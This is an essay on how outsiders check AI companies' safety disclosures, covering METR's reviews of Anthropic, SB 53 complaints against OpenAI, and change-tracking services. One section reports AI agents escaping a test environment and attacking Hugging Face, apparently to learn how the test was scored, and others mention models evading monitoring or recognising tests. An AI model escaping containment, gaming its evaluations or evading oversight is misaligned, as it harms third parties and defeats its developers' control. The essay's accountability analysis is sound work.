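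Google published a card on April 16, about three weeks after the release. Policy researchers called it sparse and pointed out that it didn't mention Google's safety framework. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

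The criticism probably made Google publish the card earlier, since Google had said it was waiting for the general release, which came only in June. It helped that the journalists only had to know that Google had promised a document and hadn't published it, and didn't need to understand the model's abilities. Making Google publish a good one was harder, because no regulator could enforce a voluntary promise.

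### What METR found with inside access

METR can check some of what other readers have to take on trust. It raises money through donations and says on its website that the major AI companies have given it access and free tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers who saw only the total could not have caught this error. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone,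 but it agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

Under the safety framework Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the company crosses a threshold if it observes or expects model progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. The contents list of its August *Risk Report* (2026) shows that Anthropic had changed this threshold since February, so readers comparing the two reports also had to allow for that. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

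METR read the private version of Anthropic's report. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

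METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had set a threshold at 2, and the public wording made an estimate of 1.97 sound safely below it. Even a careful reader could have finished all 186 public pages without learning how unsure Anthropic was.

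METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens.

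Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, METR's main figure was 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR could not rule out a true rate nearer 1.3 or 3. It is therefore hard to say that Anthropic's August number was wrong. The stronger criticism is that the public sentence conveyed too much confidence.

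Some of METR's evidence concerned models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz explains that these models rule out an argument someone could make from the public models alone, that the pace had stayed the same apart from a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. A system card published at release can't give outsiders this information in time, because the company may have been using the model for its own research for months.

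The news agency AP (2026) reported METR's estimate the same day. A day later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, compared the public text with Anthropic's framework. She concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed its threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It amended the filing on November 10 to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

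Anthropic responded quickly compared with the other cases, but METR's assessment was not the only reason. Anthropic was already moving in that direction before the assessment came out, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to be careful about what it leaves out. Seeing METR's conclusions before the public did may also have influenced it. Still, nearly three months passed between the August report and the public correction, which is a long time when the question is whether progress has doubled in speed.

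### Who decides what the evaluators may publish

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety framework, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz accepts the redactions in exchange for the investigation, but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

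METR had been free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Without that freedom, readers could not tell whether a report was complete or missing its most important pages. METR similarly reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that except where noted, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, so it could judge whether the removals were reasonable.

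An evaluator with weaker publication rights may still face fewer redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto it altogether, but Anthropic made no redactions. The three METR researchers relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. The November team saw far more, so Anthropic had much more to remove. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company is with its evaluators.

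Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced more permanent arrangements with embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a company. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Six METR staff have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

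OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation a broad view, which should help it notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI divides the work among four, so a mistake or a falling-out at one of them would do less damage. OpenAI's terms allow for delay, which is a weakness because a warning about a model is much less useful once the next model is out. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is also too flattering, because the companies invited these assessors, while a bank has no choice about being examined. METR now has a role at both companies, which makes it nearly as hard to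 replace as the editor who adds about half of the entries in the AI Incident Database.

### The case for organised scrutiny

Some people who work on AI safety want a dedicated organisation to read system cards and risk reports. They expect the documents to get worse. As models become more dangerous, an honest report could bring in regulators, frighten the public or unsettle the company's staff, so companies will have stronger reasons to mislead. They also expect companies to keep more of the evidence secret because it would help competitors, and outsiders to have less time to read each card before the next model arrives.

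Companies may also hand more of the writing to AI while it is just good enough to produce a passable card. Relying on it is riskiest at that stage, because nobody would rely on an AI that was obviously bad at the task, and relying on a very good one would be fine. Anthropic has already given its model a part in the process. The August risk report contains a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

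Some changes should improve the cards. AI can repeat experiments and read test transcripts that no human team would have time for, and companies may put more effort into documents that governments have started to read. Those who want a dedicated organisation for this work accept both points but expect the pressure to mislead to outweigh them. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's disclosures in August were franker than Mowshowitz had expected, but its public wording on the highest-stakes question was less frank than its private wording.

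The organisation would publish a critical review of each card, checking whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether a reassuring result has another explanation. For example, a model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Reviewers would send the relevant pages to each test's designers and ask how they interpret the results. They would also keep a ranked list of improvements to share with company staff, and press companies to show a trusted outsider any private evidence they rely on. In return, companies might give the reviewers their best internal models to help them read the cards.

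A paid staff would solve the volunteer's dilemma for these documents and could divide the work by expertise, with a biologist reviewing the biology sections. Reviewers still couldn't fill in missing evidence unless they had access like METR's. The people proposing the organisation also warn that criticising a company for a poor card while ignoring a competitor that published none would encourage both companies to publish less. Anthropic's disclosure about its biological weapons filters brought it a damaging headline, which a company that kept a similar failure private would have avoided.

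They propose attaching a question about competitors to every criticism. A reviewer who objects to something a company did in training would add that a rival has not said whether it did the same, and would call on the rival to answer. This seems sensible, and the Gemini case shows that journalists will write about a missing document. It works less well when a company publishes a document but leaves out one awkward fact, because nobody outside the company knows to ask about it. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish something, but they can still choose to say less. Reviewers would need to be at least as hard on vague cards as on candid ones, even though candid cards give them much more to criticise.

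## OpenAI and California's AI safety law: a watchdog's complaints

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In February and again in September, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that compares AI companies' promises with their releases, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not following its own framework. OpenAI denied it both times. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a break-in by the company's AI agents and under much older laws.

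### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53's main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities and the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one. The law is about catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

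Legislators let the companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to disclose "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by making minimal commitments and keeping them.

The transparency report for each new model, which can be part of a system card, must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, and their results. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about how well it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but this exception doesn't excuse a failure to follow the framework.

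Companies may still weaken their promises, but they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Tarn AI, the invented company that quietly changed "before release" to "before general release", would have had to explain why it added "general", unless it decided that the change wasn't material. It would also have had to publish a transparency report as soon as its partners got the model, because under SB 53, giving a model to a third party for use counts as deploying it.

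Only the state attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53, so Midas can complain but can't take OpenAI to court under that law. The penalty depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. Employees who work on the most serious risks may have seen evidence that no outside reader could find, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report violations to the attorney general.

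### Reports that the public can't read

Companies also send some records to the state in confidence. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

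The office's cybersecurity centre takes both kinds of report through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites the public to use the portal too. Staff must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that they too may get versions with trade secrets removed. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary without company names, which may show how often serious incidents happen but won't help anyone check a particular company. For that, outsiders still have only the frameworks, the system cards and whatever else companies choose to publish.

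### A small group that checks promises

Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project, which runs Watchtower, a dashboard that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. An earlier tracker recorded which companies had published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit. Gallagher shows in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, that some Watchtower cases require much more judgment than others.

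The simplest case involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% on the same test. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding, but anyone could see that the score was over the limit.

In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance, so Midas asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the old evaluations applied. When Midas asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done extra evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own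 model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This is plausible, but only Google knows whether it is true.

This kind of checking takes little scientific knowledge, as with spotting the missing Gemini 2.5 Pro card. But it means accusing a large company of breaking its word, which can carry legal and financial risks. In 2025, during its legal fight with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Midas and several other nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring plans. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Johnston says insurers then refused to cover his group.

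In Diekmann's model of the volunteer's dilemma, the only burden on the volunteer is the effort of acting. A subpoena adds legal fees and weeks of searching through old messages, and a group without insurance may have to be careful about what it publishes. Midas continued its work, though a student with a blog might reasonably have stopped.

### The February complaint: safeguards for a coding model

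OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main set of safety rules. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports what Midas found when it compared the release with those rules.

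The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. Midas looked for these safeguards in the model's safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29, according to Gallagher, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Midas concluded that OpenAI had rated the model "high" and then released it without the corresponding safeguards.

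OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the rule. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report.

OpenAI released the model and the clarification excusing it at the same time. If OpenAI thought its rule was unclear, it could have rewritten the rule first, and SB 53 would have required it to publicly justify any material change. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Steven Adler agreed.

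It is harder to say whether the model was dangerous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Midas objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. This is a good reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but it doesn't show that it was wrong. Midas had a stronger case that OpenAI had mishandled its own rule than that it had released an unsafe model. Mishandling the rule is an offence under SB 53, whether or not anyone was in danger.

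The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It has not announced any action on the complaint. This silence is normal for prosecutors, but it keeps watchers from learning whether officials rejected the argument, needed better evidence or never looked at the complaint.

### The September complaint: missing risk tiers

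In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as its framework under SB 53. It kept the Preparedness Framework in use alongside it. In September, Midas accused OpenAI of breaking the new framework with three releases. Nolan and Forlini (2026) described the complaint in the Fortune article *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

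OpenAI's promises cover four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for each except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives people only in narrow situations after heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model has roughly the impact of an expert and can reliably avoid detection. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

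OpenAI then explains how it uses the tiers:

- "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".
- When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- It records the results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch.

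OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Nolan and Forlini, none of the three system cards had a section on any of the four categories or mentioned a tier. OpenAI did rate the models under the Preparedness Framework, and Astra reached "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

A reader can work out part of the missing information from those ratings. Under the Preparedness Framework, a "critical" model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. This closely matches Tier 3 for cyber offence in the May document, so Astra presumably belongs there. But the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, so readers can't infer the missing information about that risk. By September this was the most worrying gap, because OpenAI had disclosed weeks earlier that its agents had escaped from a test.

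OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and invested heavily in evaluating risks. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements. When it published that document, OpenAI had similarly said on its website that it applied "relevant parts" of the older approach, but neither statement explained why the tiers were missing.

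OpenAI's own wording would give it a better defence. It promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", never explicitly said it would publish them, and warned that most of its tiers for loss of control were still exploratory. But SB 53 separately requires a public summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have summarised what it found. If it considered the tiers impracticable, it could have said so briefly. The complaint therefore looks strong on loss of control, weaker on cyber offence, where OpenAI published a similar rating under another name, and weakest on manipulation, for which there were no tiers to assign.

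Midas caught the omission within two weeks of Astra's release, but nearly three months after the first of the three cards was published. ConductAtlas (2026), an automatic tracker, was monitoring the framework's web page in early September and logged a change to the related links. It didn't catch the omission, because leaving a tier out of a system card doesn't change that page. To catch it, someone had to remember what OpenAI had promised in May and notice that it was missing from the cards.

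As with the February complaint, the attorney general has announced no action specifically on the missing tiers.

### Why companies may promise less

The May framework would also make another complaint like February's much harder to bring, because it doesn't attach a particular safeguard to any of its tiers. OpenAI says it "tailors" its measures to the model "as appropriate". The May framework is the only one OpenAI named as its framework under California law. A lawyer might still argue that the more detailed promises in the Preparedness Framework are binding, because OpenAI says the two frameworks together describe its practices.

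Anthropic had already done something similar. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Gallagher writes, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them, while Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that policy's central commitment, to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards.

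SB 53 rewards this kind of caution because companies risk a penalty for breaking specific promises but not for making only vague ones. As Johnston told Fortune, the law leaves it "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", so they can choose rules that they can hardly break.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, has argued that this flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. This seems the better answer, since even a simple minimum standard, such as requiring companies to publish a rating for each kind of risk or explain why there isn't one, would have settled most of the September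 dispute in advance.

The penalties are unlikely to change a large company's behaviour by themselves. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, and Gallagher values the company at $730 billion. Bad publicity, or a regulator asking for more documents, would probably trouble OpenAI more than the fine.

### Who reads the records for the state

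Before SB 53 took effect, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, warned that the law contained no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Midas's two complaints followed this pattern, known as fire-alarm oversight. Midas, an outsider, read the documents and a magazine reported its findings, but the attorney general, the only official who could act, took no public action.

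In a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature, the attorney general's Department of Justice estimated that an earlier version of the bill would require eight positions, including attorneys, analysts and legal secretaries. It put the cost at about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and said it couldn't do the work without new money. The estimate covered investigations, enforcement and reading incident reports, but the final law assigned the reading of those reports to the emergency office.

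Eight people would be a tiny part of either organisation. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists 6,093 positions at the Department of Justice and 1,914 at the emergency office in the governor's budget for 2026–27. The department also has to deal with firearms, illegal gambling and consumer fraud, while the emergency office distributes disaster grants and is years behind in replacing the state's emergency telephone system. Still, a systematic check like Midas's would cost the state very little. Only a few companies are large enough for the main duties to apply, so one lawyer and one technical analyst could compare every new system card with its framework.

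Officials would then have to judge whether the companies' claims are true, which is much harder. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California could do this. Under SB 53, as the report describes it, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The state is already well into the first part, but Singer and his colleagues say verification requires a stronger network of people who can evaluate models and better reporting of serious incidents to the government. They say California also needs a plan for AI that fully automates its own development.

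They list basic questions that the state still has to settle, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. The question of detail was central to the September complaint. The Legislature may have to settle it, because SB 53 doesn't expressly give any agency the power to demand more detail. The law also doesn't provide for routine audits or inspections. ARI describes this more accurately than Carnegie does, although the attorney general can use a subpoena once an investigation has begun.

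Few people have the expertise for this work, and the AI companies that the state has to check also want to hire them. By the time Carnegie published the report in November, one of its writers had joined California's emergency office and another had joined Anthropic. Ball, one of its advisers, had joined OpenAI.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's approach but does more to ensure that someone reads what developers publish. From January 2027, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers and can charge them for its costs, which should protect its staff from the yearly competition for public money. The office will also have continuing oversight duties, so it can review system cards without waiting for a scandal.

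The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

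The Commission can also see more than Midas can. OpenAI calls its May framework the "publicly available summary" of a document it keeps for the EU's code of practice, and companies that sign the code agree to give the Commission the full version and a report on each model. Midas had to infer from OpenAI's silence that it had assigned no tiers. A Commission official could read the report on GPT-6 Astra or ask OpenAI.

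### A break-in that the law didn't cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

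The state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, though it sounds like the kind of event a law on frontier AI should cover. The reason is the law's four-part definition of a critical safety incident. Under two of the parts, theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts if it causes death or injury. A third part covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The agents broke into computers, but nobody reported that anyone had been hurt.

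The fourth part of the definition comes closer, covering a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke this behavior. Agents that escape from a test environment have arguably got around their developer's controls. But the state would also have to show that they deceived OpenAI and that the way they did it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could easily read this definition and decide that it has nothing to report.

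As a result, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to tell the emergency office about the attack. It disclosed the break-in itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI fought SB 53 but now wants the state to strengthen it, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

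The attorney general, Rob Bonta, moved much faster on the break-in than on either of Midas's complaints. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the office added that it was continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta sued on November 16, about four months after the break-in.

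The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, activities that endanger or interfere with a whole community. The state can sue under either without showing that an event met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

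The state's case depends partly on what OpenAI had published. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, while it knew that the safeguards were inadequate and failed to follow its own internal policies. Midas had also been accusing OpenAI of saying one thing and doing another, but there is no sign that Midas's complaints prompted the lawsuit. OpenAI's public statements became useful to the state mainly after the harm was done, when Bonta's office had an attack on another company to investigate and its lawyers could compare OpenAI's assurances with what had happened.

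OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state's lawyers dispute this, saying that OpenAI answered their subpoenas with publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

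OpenAI told the state's lawyers that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Midas could not have found that number in any framework or system card. But by their own account, the lawyers still knew little about most of those incidents nearly seven weeks after serving a subpoena.

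## Automatic trackers of changes to AI companies' documents

The Midas Project could complain in September because somebody there remembered what OpenAI had promised in May. An automatic tracker can take over some of this work. It saves a copy of a document at regular intervals, compares it with the previous copy and alerts people when the text has changed. In the Tarn AI example, a tracker would probably have found the altered safety framework within a day instead of five weeks, but somebody would still have had to see why the word "general" mattered.

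### From web page to alert

Open Terms Archive is a free, open-source system that tracks the published terms and policies of online services. Its *Main concepts* explains how it works. Someone first writes a short file giving the document's web address and the part of the page that holds the text. The program fetches the page several times a day and stores a raw copy. It then extracts the text and removes menus, advertisements, and insignificant details that change constantly, such as "posted three days ago". If the remaining text differs from the last version, the program records a new one and can notify anyone who follows the document.

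Most of the difficulty is in cleaning the pages. The program must remove material such as advertisements, which would trigger false alerts when they change, without also removing a paragraph that the company has just rewritten. If it does remove such a paragraph, a maintainer who finds the mistake can correct the instructions and extract the right text from the saved raw copies, but the alert will be late.

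Open Terms Archive's generative AI collection, based at the University of Bremen, has covered 56 documents from 12 services since November 2025. It checks each document twice a day, which makes about 41,000 checks a year. Even if only one check in a hundred produced a false alarm, the maintainers would have more than one to deal with every day.

An earlier collection covered 141 documents from 48 AI services. A law clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, started it in September 2023 to see how well AI services complied with draft laws, and volunteers took over when the research project ended. Open Terms Archive says tracking stopped on December 1, 2025. The Bremen collection, which was three weeks old at the time, covers a quarter as many services. It lists one known reuse of its data, by the Platform Governance Archive, also a Bremen project. Anyone can use the data, and others may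 do so without reporting it, but there is little sign of a large audience.

### A tracker with paying customers

ConductAtlas, the service that was watching OpenAI's framework page in September, is funded differently. Leshane Jackson runs it, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026). Anyone can read the archive for free, but same-day alerts on up to ten platforms cost $19 a month. ConductAtlas aims that plan at advertisers, sellers, creators and developers who depend on those platforms. These customers don't face the volunteer's dilemma, because a developer whose supplier changes its terms needs to know about the change regardless of what anyone else does.

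ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, which covers 59 AI platforms, reported in September 2026 that the French developer Mistral had narrowed customers' right to object to new commercial terms. A few days later, it reported that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had removed a statement that it didn't sell or share personal data for certain kinds of advertising. A business can act on either report by asking questions or changing supplier.

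Tracking changes to safety frameworks is harder to sell as a service, because few businesses lose money when an AI company weakens a promise about biological weapons. An investor, by contrast, may profit from spotting a changed sentence in a company's annual report. ConductAtlas does track some safety documents, including OpenAI's system cards, but in October its only Google DeepMind document was still marked "Monitoring pending".

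### Three alerts about formatting

ConductAtlas logged changes to the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on several days in September 2026, including the 5th, 9th and 10th. On September 5 it counted one added sentence and three modified ones (ConductAtlas, 2026). The page's title had changed from "OpenAI" to the framework's full name, the word "Loading…" had disappeared, and a message that the browser couldn't play a video had appeared among the links to other articles.

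On September 9, the title was short again, "Loading…" was back, and there was a new link to an article about research grants (ConductAtlas, 2026). A day later, the full title was back and "Loading…" was gone. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) rated this last change "low" in severity and correctly reported that it had no material effect. The program had probably saved the page before it finished loading on some days and after on others. The same two differences had appeared and disappeared in July.

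ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* has 22 entries for this page between July 4 and September 30, not counting the first snapshot. Fifteen of them describe what changed, and all 15 concern titles, loading signs, an audio button or links to other articles. A subscriber who opened those alerts would have had good reason to ignore the next one. The service's published method includes a step meant to prevent such alerts, in which it compares the text of a changed page with the last copy to confirm that the change is substantive.

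The page the log covers is an announcement of about eight sentences that links to the framework, a separate PDF. If OpenAI had replaced the PDF without changing the announcement, these comparisons would not have detected it. Yet the September 4 entry includes the claim that the framework document "remains unchanged in substance", which nobody could know from comparing two copies of the announcement. This is a worse problem than a false alarm, which wastes a few minutes, because a false reassurance may stop someone from opening the PDF.

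### The tracker's own mistakes

Some summaries also misdescribed what was on the page. OpenAI's website had put a recent article about the Hugging Face incident, the July attack by OpenAI's agents, in the "Keep reading" list below the framework. On August 27 ConductAtlas reported this as a new entry in the framework, which would have meant that OpenAI was revising its safety rules in response to the attack. When the article dropped off the list on September 7, ConductAtlas reported that the framework had "removed a reference" to the incident, which a suspicious reader could easily have taken for a cover-up.

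The summary for September 4 wrongly said that the reference to the Hugging Face article was gone. The text that ConductAtlas saved that day still contains it, as the comparison with September 5 shows.

The service later caught part of the problem itself. It began using a new text-extraction program on October 7 and withdrew the September 5 record a day later. ConductAtlas' *This record has been withdrawn* (2026) explains that the new program found the same text in both copies, and calls the record "an artifact of how we read the page". ConductAtlas withdrew the September 4 record for the same reason. The two notices are numbered 1100 and 1102, so if the numbering starts at one, the service had made more than a thousand corrections by then. On October 11 it made a more serious correction, withdrawing an analysis based on its latest published copy of an OpenAI document because that copy "was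 not the document".

ConductAtlas deserves credit for publishing these corrections, since quietly deleting its mistakes would make it look more reliable than it is. But the September 5 record stood uncorrected for 33 days, and the service offers its records as references suitable for legal filings. A lawyer or journalist should read both saved copies and then the company's own document before relying on an alert.

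### What a comparison can't find

A tracker only compares a document with earlier versions of the same document, so even one monitoring the PDF would have missed the absence of risk tiers from OpenAI's system cards. A different program could have caught it if someone had read the framework in May, listed everything OpenAI had promised to publish, and had the program search each new system card for each item. A search for "tier" would have raised an alert in June, on the day of the first release. This takes more work than giving a tracker a web address, because a person has to turn vague sentences into a list and update it whenever the framework changes. The results would also be open to dispute when a promise is as hedged as OpenAI's was.

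A tracker can mistake text that moves between documents for deleted text. In February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights from its main privacy policy to a separate addendum. A tracker watching only the main policy would have reported the section as deleted.

That example comes from *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied how 11 AI providers changed their privacy documents up to August 2025. The researchers recovered old versions from the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover much more than AI, so their 74 policy versions come from the other nine companies. Their program paired each old sentence with the most similar new one. It counted the pair as a modification if the sentences were more than half alike on a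 standard similarity score, and otherwise treated the old sentence as deleted. Two of the researchers then sorted the 3,463 edits by subject, and agreed on 92.8% of them before discussing the rest.

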